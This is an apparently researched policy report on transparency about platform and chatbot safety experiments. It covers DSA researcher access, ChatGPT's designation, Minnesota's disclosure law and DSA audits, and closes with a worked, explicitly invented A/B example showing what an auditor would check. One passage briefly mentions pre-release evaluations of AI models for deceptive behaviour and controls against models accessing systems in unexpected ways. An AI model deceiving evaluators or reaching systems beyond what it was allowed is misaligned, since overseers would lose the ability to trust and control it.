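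Goanta and Iamnitchi's team even failed to prove that they worked at a university, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator that made the decision. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They had treated the application like a request for research funding, but later concluded that it was a legal procedure for which a university needs lawyers, security staff and data protection officers. Two members of the team had taken part in a pilot of the scheme, so a less prepared group would probably have done no better.

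The low number of applications may therefore reflect the work involved more than a lack of interest. Each platform also requires its own application, so a researcher comparing teen protections on four social networks would need four approvals. Even after approval, the data may not arrive quickly. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, a company that thinks a researcher isn't entitled to any data may be able to challenge the request under Irish appeal rules.

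Applicants also have trouble finding out what to request. Companies must publish catalogues of their data, including data on their measures to reduce risks. The catalogues need not be complete, and Bruns describes the existing ones as "underdeveloped and highly superficial". A researcher who has never heard of an experiment has to guess that it took place and then explain to a regulator why they need its results.

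### How much of ChatGPT the rules cover

The Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA on 31 August 2026. *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) describes it as the first AI chatbot to come under the act. OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (Slaughter and May, 2026).

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine because the DSA has no category for chatbots. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put its search users in the EU at 159.1 million and point out that many conversations involve no web search. The decision does not appear to separate search from these other conversations. The Commission has previously covered only part of a product, when it designated Snapchat for its social networking but not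 its messaging.

The scope of the designation matters for nearly every safety feature that OpenAI has announced. If it covers only search, a researcher could request tests of how ChatGPT chooses its sources, but perhaps not tests of parental alerts or the safety router. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including the chat function as a "related system", since companies must also assess risks from systems related to the designated service. That argument seems fairly strong for crisis classifiers, because a teenager who asks ChatGPT to search the web for suicide methods is using the search function, and ChatGPT's response is part of the risk.

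Nobody will get ChatGPT data through this route soon. If a researcher applied on 4 January 2027 and the regulator took its full 80 working days, OpenAI would receive the request around the end of April. One round of objections could delay the data until late May, nine months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens.

The DSA already covers some AI features inside other designated services. In the first week of the scheme, AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, requested data on the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results. Its *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains that the group wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that AlgorithmWatch is already using its access as a vetted researcher, but AlgorithmWatch's own account describes only an application. Bruns's notes, written 12 days after Vermeulen and Lemoine's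 article, also suggest that the application was still awaiting approval.

### When the supplied data are incomplete

Researchers who get access still have to check whether the company has given them everything. A separate provision, Article 40(12), covers data that are already public on a platform, such as posts and view counts. Researchers have used the interfaces that companies provide for these data for several years, and Goanta and Iamnitchi call TikTok's interface "mysteriously incomplete". In *TikTok's Research API* (2025), Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues tested it by requesting information on videos that users had donated from their own viewing histories. The interface returned nothing for about one video in eight, including some advertisements and some of TikTok's own videos, for no apparent reason.

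Gaps like this can make it look as if there is an effect when there is none. Suppose a platform has 1,000 videos promoting self-harm both before and after it launches a new filter. If the interface begins to omit one in eight of them in the month of the launch, researchers will count 875 and conclude that the filter removed 12.5%. Steady omissions would distort the comparison less, because they would affect both counts equally.

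In 2021, Facebook admitted a bigger error. A dataset it had supplied to academics left out about half of its American users. It included only people whose political leanings the company could infer, so it overrepresented the politically active. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed the problem when he compared the dataset with a report Facebook had published.

Researchers discovered both errors because they could compare the supplied data with other data. A/B test results have no public counterpart. If a company left out the accounts where a crisis prompt failed to load, the remaining table could look normal, and a vetted researcher would need the original assignment records to notice the omission. The delegated regulation helps a little by requiring companies to supply documentation such as codebooks and changelogs.

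Access to public data also depends heavily on the company. X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three quarters, according to Bruns's notes on another talk. The Commission has fined X, partly for obstructing researchers, and in October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give adequate access. These cases show that the Commission will enforce Article 40, but none concerns the results of an experiment.

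### Minnesota's duty to publish

Minnesota chose a different approach, making companies publish information about their experiments. The Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025), section 325M.33 of the state's statutes, requires platforms to describe on their websites "all product experiments" that involved at least 1,000 users, including the experimental conditions and certain results for each one.

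The Minnesota Legislature's *Definitions* limit "user" to account holders in Minnesota, so the threshold is slightly higher than it looks. This makes little difference to a large platform. If three million Minnesotans have accounts, a random 1% release reaches about 30,000. The definitions don't cover "product experiment", so a company could claim that a staged rollout without a random control group is not one.

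The law is much weaker on results. It requires them only for users' viewing of, or engagement with, content that:

- users say is of high or low quality;
- matches or goes against the preferences users have expressed;
- violates the platform's policies.

A test of a filter for self-harm images fits this list well. But TikTok would have had to disclose only that it tested its 60-minute prompt, not that average use fell by just a minute and a half. Instagram could have described its test of hidden like counts without mentioning that teenagers compared themselves with others less often. The list also leaves out effects on sleep, mood and unwanted contact, unless the contact involved content that broke the platform's rules.

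Another clause requires platforms to publish how much time people at various percentiles spend on the service, from the 10th to the 99.9th. Figures for the 99th percentile could reveal a large change among the heaviest users that an average would hide. But the section gives no schedule for updating these figures, and researchers would need them from both before and after a launch.

Requiring companies to list every experiment would also address selective publication, because readers could see when a company had tried eight versions of a reminder and announced only the one that worked. But the list could be very long. In a 2017 article in *Harvard Business Review*, Kohavi and Thomke reported that leading technology companies each ran more than 10,000 online experiments a year. Few parents would find a test of crisis prompts among thousands of unrelated ones unless the platform made the list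 searchable.

Minnesota's law appears not to cover most chatbots. It defines a social media platform as a service where account holders create, share and view user-generated content for a substantial purpose such as social interaction, whereas in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation one person talks privately to a machine. The law also excludes "an Internet search provider", so the search function that brought ChatGPT under the EU's rules could help exempt it in Minnesota. The law may still cover chatbots built into social networks. Instagram is clearly a social media platform, and a duty to describe "all" its experiments could plausibly include tests of an AI character in its messages.

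NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the law in July 2025, arguing that it violates the First Amendment by compelling companies to speak. Its 2026 suit against Minnesota is a separate case about warning labels. The Minnesota Legislature has since amended section 325M.33 to require platforms, from 1 July 2027, to explain how they estimate users' ages. The amendment, *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138*, leaves the clause on experiments unchanged. That shows that lawmakers still want the clause, but a court can block it even while it remains in the statute. There is no clear public sign that any platform has posted the required list.

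### Other regulators with powers over tests

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act gives the communications regulator, Ofcom, unusually direct powers to demand information from a company and to make it demonstrate in real time how its systems work, including by running a test while officials watch. For example, Ofcom could ask a platform to show what happens when an adult account messages a 14-year-old. Outside researchers would have to create both accounts themselves, and they couldn't be sure that the platform treated them normally. Ofcom said in 2024 that the Act covered chatbots that search several websites or let users share what they generate with others, which left it unclear whether some private companion chatbots were covered.

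British researchers have no equivalent of the EU's vetted access, although a 2025 law lets ministers create one. In September 2026, a government-funded taskforce concluded that researchers still face significant barriers to the data they need (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Meta has agreed to default time limits and night-time restrictions for American teenagers, and the British government expects similar protections for UK users. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026), the taskforce's lead author asks who will be able to establish independently whether these protections work.

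In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure, test and monitor the negative effects of companion chatbots on children, before and after release. These questions cover almost exactly the evidence missing on this subject. But the FTC keeps trade secrets confidential and usually publishes only a general report. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish its findings until September 2024.

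The EU's AI Act applies to chatbots through the models that power them. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Those whose models pose systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour and report serious incidents. These duties would cover a safety evaluation of a model like GPT-5, but they are poorly suited to a parental alert or a helpline box, which a company can change without changing the model. They also do not require the company to test either feature on users.

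### The case for secrecy

Companies' most practical reason for keeping experiments private is that disclosure helps people evade protections. A spammer who knows that a filter acts after 50 messages can send 49. This is a good reason to keep thresholds and detection rules secret, but it rarely applies to the measured effect. A spammer would learn almost nothing about evading the filter from a report that it reduced reported spam by 30%, with a margin of error of four points.

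Disclosure can also change how people behave during a test. Telling users they have a new well-being feature could create the kind of expectation effects that Meta cited when explaining why it stopped Project Mercury. This problem ends with the test, so it justifies delaying disclosure but not withholding it permanently. A company could register its plan privately before the test and publish the plan and results afterwards.

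Platforms opposed the EU's access rules partly by arguing that their data were too sensitive for researchers to handle. Bruns counters that the same platforms regularly sell such data to paying customers. That criticism is fair for public posts but less convincing for conversations about suicide, where a leak could be devastating and even records without names might identify someone. But outsiders usually don't need those conversations to check an experiment's result. They could recalculate the estimate and its margin of error from the number of users in each group and the number with each outcome.

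The argument from compelled speech applies mainly in the United States. Courts there are more likely to uphold laws that make businesses disclose plain facts about their products than laws that make them express opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Minnesota's requirement that platforms explain how they judge the "quality" of content is open to a similar objection. Its clause on experiments may be easier to defend, because the number of people in an experiment is much closer to a plain fact. But the clause could still be challenged, because one of the results it requires depends on which content violates the platform's own policies, and this can be a matter of opinion.

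### Consent and the people in the control group

Critics of secret testing usually start with an experiment that Facebook ran for one week in January 2012. Facebook reduced the number of positive or negative posts in some people's news feeds to see whether this changed the emotions in their own posts. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results of the study, which included 689,003 users, in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Those who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand.

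Facebook's attempt to alter users' moods had a tiny effect, but many people were furious that it hadn't asked users first. The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. The journal later published an expression of concern that the study may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

The episode also gave companies a reason to keep experimenting but stop publishing the results. Facebook changed its feed all the time, but the public objected to a change whose effects researchers had measured and published.

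Psychologists have since studied this reaction. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), Meyer, Heck and colleagues reported 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety precautions when inserting a tube into a vein. Some participants read that the director would print the precautions on every doctor's badge, and others that the director would hang them on posters. A third group read that the director would randomly assign patients to doctors with either the badge or the poster, then keep whichever saved more lives. People objected considerably more to the experiment than to either policy, although nobody knew which policy was better.

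If this finding applies to safety features, a company could face more criticism for testing two crisis prompts than for picking one at random and launching it untested. That would be bad for users, because an untested feature also exposes people to risk without their consent, and without anyone learning whether it works.

The finding is disputed. In *Critical Condition*, Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) found that people did not dislike a company's experiment more than they disliked the worst version it tested. By that account, people were angry at Facebook mostly because it hid friends' happy posts, which they would also have disliked as a policy for everyone. The two papers used different scenarios and methods of comparison, so both could be partly right. They lead to different predictions about a crisis prompt. If Mislavsky and colleagues are right, comparing two sensible wordings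 should cause little anger, but an experiment whose control group gets no prompt might be as unpopular as giving nobody the prompt.

People in the control group of a safety experiment have the strongest complaint, because they may miss a protection that would have helped them. How serious the complaint is depends on what the company already knows. Before the test, a crisis prompt might help people or drive them away from the conversation, so the control group could be better off without it. Once the results clearly favour the prompt, the company needs to justify every further week of withholding it. Outsiders can judge whether the company stopped in time only if they know the size of the control group, the interim results and the date when the group got the feature.

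A company could ask all adult users in advance whether they are willing to take part in safety tests, and let them change their minds, rather than ask for consent at the moment of crisis. A request to join a study would be a strange reply to someone who has just mentioned suicide, and those who agreed would probably differ from those who didn't. Asking in advance would make the results less representative, but far more people would know that such tests exist. Teenagers would also need a parent's permission, which is a problem for a feature meant to help children whose parents are part of the danger.

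Disclosure laws may also discourage companies from measuring harm at all, because a company that must publish every result has a reason to avoid tests that could embarrass it. Minnesota's law has no remedy when a company never runs the experiment. The DSA is better here because it requires companies to assess their risks, so a regulator can ask why a company with hundreds of millions of users has never tested whether its main protection for teenagers works.

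## Do existing independent audits test whether safety measures work?

Article 37 of the DSA also requires every designated service to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The company chooses and pays the auditor and must provide all relevant data. For each legal duty, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and recommends improvements where the opinion isn't positive. The company publishes the audit report and its own response.

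One of these duties, in Article 35(1), is to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks a service creates. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023) sets the rules for auditing this duty. Auditors must assess whether the measures are effective, partly by comparing how the company dealt with a risk before and after introducing them. The regulation defines a test as "measurements, experiments or other checks", and companies must give auditors the past and present measurements they use to monitor their own compliance. An auditor therefore has good grounds to ask for A/B test results, for example those for a block on messages from strangers.

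### Methods borrowed from financial auditing

Three accountancy firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, as Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports. The first audits followed an international assurance standard, ISAE 3000, which takes its ways of gathering evidence from the auditing of company accounts. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, list five. An auditor could apply them to a crisis prompt like this:

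| Method | What the auditor might do |
|---|---|
| Inspection | Read the policy, the code and the record of when the company switched the prompt on |
| Observation | Watch an engineer type a message that triggers the prompt |
| Inquiry | Ask the product team how it chose the classifier's threshold |
| Confirmation | Ask the helpline whether the number in the box is correct |
| Re-performance | Send the same message independently and see whether the box appears |

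A prompt could pass all five checks without helping anyone. Re-performance could in principle go further if an auditor also reran the company's analysis of an A/B test.

The DSA requires platforms to send a receipt to people who report illegal content. In its first audit of Facebook, EY inspected a report submitted through Facebook's form and confirmed that Facebook had sent a receipt automatically and without undue delay. This is evidence that the receipt exists, but it doesn't show whether Facebook removed the content or whether the person who reported it was any safer.

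An auditor may need only one example to check an automatic receipt, since simple software does the same thing every time. Testing a crisis classifier would require a large sample, because it can get one message right and miss most others. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that auditors described their tests so abstractly that readers could not tell whether they had tried different accounts, inputs or screens.

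EY also stated in its report on YouTube that it gives no opinion or assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the service's algorithmic systems, which limits what readers can conclude about software of this kind. Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn.

### The same duties, checked differently

Solarova and colleagues compared four reports from the first round: EY's on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG's on TikTok. All covered August 2023 to June 2024. Two of the researchers read each report in full and recorded how the auditors had checked three duties that depend on algorithms.

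| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the feed recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the setting | Checked that the setting was available and easy to reach | Could not determine whether the setting had worked throughout the period |
| Show no profile-based ads to users known to be minors | Reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors, leaving age detection unexamined |
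| Use no sensitive data, such as health or religion, to target ads | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Noted that advertisers were contractually responsible for their data | Tested whether the system blocked ads with banned keywords |

Only EY's check of YouTube's feed setting came close to measuring an effect, but the report omits how much the recommendations changed. EY used a weaker check for the same duty at Meta, so audits can differ in rigor even when the same firm does them. A parent comparing the reports might conclude that YouTube and Meta were equally good at identifying children, even though EY examined how YouTube sorted users but accepted users' stated ages at Meta.

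Solarova and colleagues also noticed that the candour of TikTok's auditor, KPMG, seemed to hurt the platform. TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted that it lacked evidence, while YouTube received positive ones for claims without published statistics. With only four reports, this could be a coincidence, but auditors have a reason to write more vaguely if such admissions hurt their clients.

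None of the four reports included a test of how the algorithms behave for different users over time, which was their main gap. Solarova and colleagues recommend simulating users, recording what the platform shows them and repeating this for weeks. They read only the public versions of the reports, so confidential annexes may describe better tests. They also left out X, whose auditor was the most critical in the first round.

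### A behavioural audit of TikTok

Some of the same researchers have since carried out an audit of the kind they recommend. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) tested whether TikTok obeys the ban on profile-based advertising to minors. They created pairs of automated accounts with the same gender, location and interest, one for a fictional 16- or 17-year-old and the other for a fictional 20- or 21-year-old.

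The team spent a day establishing each account's interest in beauty, fitness or gaming. Then, for ten days in December 2025, it ran the accounts on TikTok for an hour a day through connections in Germany. The accounts watched, liked and saved videos on their topic and skipped the rest. An AI model checked each video for advertising. Two researchers reviewed 113 of its classifications by hand and agreed with about 90% of them. The team dropped a fourth pair of accounts, which followed politics, because the model could not classify political videos reliably.

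The remaining six accounts saw 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained advertising. Adding up the results for each age group gives:

| | Three teenage accounts | Three adult accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Videos seen | 2,395 | 4,700 |
| Ads that TikTok was paid to show | 28 | 515 |
| Share of those matching the account's interest | 14% | 21% |
| Other promotional videos, such as influencer deals | 237 | 566 |
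| Share of those matching the account's interest | 92% | 80% |

The DSA's ban covers only ads that TikTok is paid to show. Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok complies with it, because they found no consistent sign that it targeted the teenagers with these ads. But the teenagers saw only 28 of them. Four (14%) matched their interests, with a 95% interval of 4% to 33%. The adult rate of 21% is well inside that range, so the test can't show that the teenagers' ads were less targeted than the adults'. For the teenage gaming account, three of seven ads were about gaming, compared with two of 21 for the other teenagers. The study's table marks this difference as statistically significant, but an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives a *p*-value of about 0.08. The evidence is much stronger that teenagers rarely saw these ads, which made up about 1% of their videos and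 11% of the adults'.

The other promotional videos closely matched the teenagers' interests. For the 16-year-old interested in beauty, 92% were about beauty, compared with 6% for the other two teenagers, a difference of 86 percentage points. Across all three teenagers, the difference ranged from 84 to 93 points. The study's design partly explains this, because an account that likes only beauty videos gets a feed full of them, and any promotion in those videos will usually be for beauty products. The teenager still sees advertising based on her interests, but TikTok may not be targeting it separately from the rest of the feed.

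The study also shows how checking that a tool exists differs from measuring whether it works. Article 26(2) requires platforms to give creators a way to declare that a video is promotional. According to DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*, auditors found all eight platforms in its comparison compliant, though some auditors checked much less rigorously than others. Solarova and colleagues accept that TikTok complies because it has such a tool. But creators had used it on only 14 of the 237 promotional videos shown to the teenage accounts, or about 6%.

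Six accounts in one country are a small sample, and test accounts can't show harm to real users. TikTok also knew the accounts' ages only from their registered birth dates, so the results don't cover teenagers who register as adults. Even so, a reader learns more about what TikTok shows teenagers from this ten-day test than from an auditor's statement that a control was in place.

### Have later audits measured effectiveness?

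The second round of audit reports came out in late 2025 and covered 23 services. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that 79% of opinions on individual duties were positive, up from 72% a year earlier, and that negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in showing that the system is maturing. Nineteen services still received a negative overall opinion, but under the audit rules a single failed duty is enough for that.

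The opinions on Article 35(1) are the closest these audits come to judging whether safety measures work. Across the 23 reports, auditors gave seven positive opinions (30%), ten positive opinions with comments (43%) and two negative opinions (9%), and reached no conclusion in four (17%).

Even a positive opinion is weak evidence that a measure reduced harm. Albert read all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors had mostly checked procedure, such as whether the company had documented its risks and linked each to a measure. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* reports that the first risk assessments and audits contained little information about the data or methods used to judge effectiveness. In the second round, KPMG still found gaps in linking safety measures to "measurable controls".

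In a partial exception, some auditors examined how accurately platforms detected illegal content, though mainly when checking other duties, according to CERRE's *Evaluating systemic risk management under the DSA*. These checks show whether a filter behaves as described, but not how much it reduced the illegal content users saw.

Holznagel, Albert, and Solarova and colleagues describe how auditors worked, but none mentions an auditor using results from a platform's A/B tests. Companies publish non-confidential versions of the audit reports, so an auditor may have seen such results without the public knowing. But a positive opinion that relied on an unpublished experiment would be hard for anyone else to check.

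Regulators have not shown whether safety measures work either. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, published its first report on online risks in November 2025. According to *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), the report lists measures that companies and civil society groups suggested but does not evaluate whether those measures work.

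Auditors in the third round, covering 2025–26, have more guidance on child safety than before, because the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* notes that companies could use these guidelines as benchmarks, which auditors could then challenge. The guidelines are not binding, so it is unclear how far auditors will apply them. They also mostly concern what a platform should have in place, such as reliable age checks and safer default settings, so an auditor could follow them closely without measuring any effect on children.

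### The case for leaving effectiveness to the regulator

Auditors are cautious partly because the DSA requires effective measures but doesn't say how effective. If a filter removes 60% of self-harm content, an auditor has no legal standard for deciding whether that is enough. EY's contract with Meta excluded "opinions of legal interpretation", and EY's assurance report made Meta responsible for defining unclear terms. The App Store audit report (Apple, 2025) likewise made Apple responsible for "developing benchmarks".

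Auditors can end up judging a company against its own standard. Facebook, for instance, defined "frequently" posting clearly illegal content as seven violations in a year, after which it blocked the user's content in the relevant country for 24 hours. The auditor, EY, recorded such definitions without saying whether they were adequate. Holznagel objects that auditors then assess compliance with the company's reading of the law instead of with the law. But he considers the published definitions one of the audits' more useful results, because outsiders can now criticise them.

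The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises auditors in many cases to give no conclusion on a duty that the Commission is already investigating. The Commission may have evidence that the auditor hasn't seen, and Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later disagrees with them. In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, including protecting minors and reducing risks, so the public got no audit opinion on the duties where the Commission had the strongest suspicions.

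These arguments justify caution about declaring that a company has broken the law, but they are much weaker as reasons not to measure. An auditor could report that a block on strangers reduced unwanted messages to teenagers by 12%, with a margin of error of four points, and leave the Commission to decide whether that is enough. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger et al., 2025) suggests sampling content before and after a platform moderates it, which also needs no legal threshold. The first sample shows what people tried to post, and the second shows what users will see. The rules also explicitly require auditors to assess effectiveness, so leaving the whole question to the regulator is hard to defend.

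Being paid by the platforms they audit may influence auditors as much as legal uncertainty does. FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, ignored the industry's advice and gave negative conclusions on how X assessed and reduced risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's open investigation and the risk that FTI's findings would conflict with the Commission's decision. X then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating.

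X was entitled to do this, and other EU rules require companies to change auditors periodically to keep auditors independent. No public evidence shows that X chose BDO for its caution. But every auditor could see that the only firm to give a client a failing grade on these duties lost the work, while 17 of the 19 services kept their auditors. FTI's criticisms were mostly about missing assessments and documents, so even the toughest audit of the first round didn't measure whether X's safety measures worked.

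### Audits of AI companies

AI companies have no equally developed system of audits. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for rigorous third-party assessment of safety and security practices at the leading companies. The authors come from 27 organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models. An audit of practices could cover how a company approves changes to its chatbot and whether it records them. That would help with silent updates, but it would not measure how the changes affected users.

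Companies also let outside evaluators test some models before release, mostly for dangerous capabilities or deceptive behaviour. Unlike an annual audit, these tests can influence a launch. But they happen too early for the features discussed here, because a company can add a parental alert or change a classifier's threshold months after the evaluators finish.

The newest commitments come from the United States. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 and agreed on dates for carrying it out on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

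| By | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical safeguards on its models |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for these safeguards, and try to convene independent board members to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

The commitments are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits. They also concern a different kind of safety from that of product features such as crisis prompts or age checks. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, doesn't mention such features, and quotes the White House as saying that the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could still choose to examine product features, and OpenAI could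 ask for that, but neither has promised to.

Of the audits discussed here, only the DSA audits clearly cover changes made after release. Each covers about a year of a live service, and auditors must consider relevant changes during that time when they choose their samples. Companies must also assess the risks of any new function likely to have a "critical impact" before deploying it. Auditors have been timid about this rule too. Albert found that in at least three of the first audits, auditors recommended clearer policies on when such an assessment is needed but didn't say whether any particular launch should have had one. Staged rollouts make the rule harder to apply, because a company could argue that a 1% test is not yet a deployment.

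ChatGPT will come under the same system in January 2027, although it is uncertain how much of the chatbot the rules cover beyond search. In the first round of audits, the reports appeared in late 2024, about 15 months after the audited period began in August 2023. On the same timetable, the first audit of ChatGPT would appear around April 2028, about 20 months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens.

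## What would an auditor need to verify a claimed effect?

Suppose a chatbot company announces that a new feature "cut unsafe replies to users in crisis by 40%". The feature is a router that sends worrying messages to a more cautious model. For a month, the company tested it on about a million users whose messages its classifier had flagged, and gave the router to half of them. Only a company of roughly ChatGPT's size would have that many flagged users. These are its invented results:

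| | Without the router | With the router |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged users | 500,000 | 497,000 |
| Users who got at least one unsafe reply | 25,000 (5%) | 14,910 (3%) |

The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 39% to 41%, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the interval is reliable only if the company assigned users at random and identified unsafe replies correctly. An auditor would have to check both, which goes well beyond the procedural checks that make up most DSA audits.

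### The plan and the list of experiments

The auditor would start with the plan that the company wrote before the test. The plan should define "in crisis" and "unsafe" and specify the main metric, the length of the test, and which users the analysis will exclude. To keep the plan secret during the test and still prove later that nobody edited it, the company can give the auditor a content hash of the document on the first day. An edited document would have a different hash.

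An auditor needs to know the exact metric because a feature can reduce the number of unsafe replies without making the model safer. Suppose users without the router get ten replies each, and users with it get six because the cautious model puts them off and they leave. If each reply is equally likely to be unsafe in both groups, the router reduces the number of unsafe replies by 40%. The share of users with at least one unsafe reply also falls from 5% to about 3%, as in the table. An auditor would therefore ask for the percentage of all replies that were unsafe and the number of users who stopped writing.

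The auditor also needs a list of every related experiment, including abandoned ones. The software that assigns users to groups is a better source than the product team, which may have forgotten failed versions or may not want to disclose them. If the company tested five versions of a router and announced the best result, the auditor should ask for a fresh test of that version. The list would also show what else the company was testing on the same users at the same time.

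### Did the software split the users as planned?

Groups of 500,000 and 497,000 look like an equal split. If the company planned to put half of the 997,000 users in each group, the expected size is 498,500, and both groups are 1,500 away from it. A chi-squared test adds up the squared gaps, each divided by the expected size:

χ² = 1,500²/498,500 + 1,500²/498,500 ≈ 9.0.

Random assignment would produce a gap this large between the planned and actual group sizes only about 0.3% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.003). Experimenters call this a sample ratio mismatch. *How to Measure Your App* (2020) lists incorrect assignment, lost data from users' devices and faulty data processing among the causes. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) says that a surprisingly large or small group usually points to an error in how engineers set up the experiment.

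A mismatch this large can still be due to chance. A company that runs 10,000 experiments a year would get about 27 of them even if it made no mistakes. The auditor shouldn't reject the 40% claim because of the mismatch, but nobody should believe the claim until the company explains the mismatch from its logs.

Missing users can distort the result more when the outcome is rare. Suppose 3,000 users disappeared from the group with the router, and in the worst case all of them had received unsafe replies. That group's true rate would be 3.6%, a fall of 28% instead of 40%. But if unsafe replies were ten times rarer, at 0.5% without the router and 0.3% with it, the same worst case would turn a 40% fall into an 80% rise. The missing users could easily be unusual. For example, the app might crash and lose the record when it switches models in the middle of a very long conversation.

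To find the cause, the auditor can compare group sizes at allocation, activation and trigger, as *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) recommends. Here, allocation is when the software assigns a user, activation is when the app receives the new setting, and trigger is when the classifier first flags a message. If the groups are equal at allocation but unequal at activation, the file that carries the setting may be too large for some phones to download. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) describes an experimentation platform that also checks what day a mismatch began and whether other experiments had one that day. The owner of the experiment then has to find the cause, fix it and run the test again.

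Two groups of equal size can still contain different kinds of people. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) checked for this in 3,204 of Meta's Lift tests, which compare users who are eligible to see an advert with a random group who are not. For each test, the paper compared the two groups on 86 characteristics, such as age, language and recent activity. About 5% of the 275,544 comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level, as expected from chance. Only 0.16% of the differences were larger than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference.

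Burtch and colleagues then did the same for 181,890 of Meta's advertising A/B tests, where 22% of the differences exceeded that threshold. Meta assigns users to these tests at random, but its algorithm then chooses which of them see each advert, so different adverts reach different kinds of people. The company in the example could make a similar mistake by comparing conversations that the router diverted with those it left alone, since the diverted ones would be more serious from the start. It should instead compare everyone flagged in one group with everyone flagged in the other.

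Four of the five authors worked for Meta, so this was not an independent audit. But it shows that checking thousands of experiments for balance is practical with access to the logs.

### Reading a sample of the conversations

The company's 5% and 3% come from an automated grader, which makes mistakes. To measure how often it does, independent clinicians would read a random sample of conversations without knowing which ones involved the router. Suppose they read 3,000 conversations from each group, one per user. In each group, the grader had marked 500 of these unsafe and 2,500 safe.

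The clinicians agree with 80% of the "unsafe" labels in both groups. Among the conversations marked safe, they find that 1% were actually unsafe without the router and 2% with it. The corrected rates are:

- without the router: 0.80 × 5% + 0.01 × 95% = 4.95%;
- with the router: 0.80 × 3% + 0.02 × 97% = 4.34%.

The estimated fall is now 12%, with an interval from a fall of 25% to a rise of 2%. The interval excludes the claimed 40% fall, and the router may not have helped at all. Most of the change in the estimate came from a difference of one percentage point in missed cases, which had a large effect because the grader had marked so many conversations safe. That difference could arise if the cautious model always included a helpline number, which the grader rewarded even when the rest of the advice was bad.

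Clinicians who rate the replies may recognise the cautious model from its style, which would unblind them. The auditor can test this by asking them to guess which version wrote each reply. If they are right far more than half the time, their expectations may have influenced their ratings.

The auditor would also reanalyze the original records with new code written from the registered plan, because rerunning the company's code will mostly reproduce the company's results. A fresh analysis is more likely to reveal choices the company made along the way, such as dropping everyone who closed the app within a minute.

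### Is the tested version still the one in use?

Even a correct result describes only the product the company tested, and no provider that Abraham and Bucknall examined lets outsiders match a live reply to a safety evaluation of the model that produced it. A model's name doesn't reliably identify its version. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Only two of the nine providers publish a list of which dated version each general name currently refers to.

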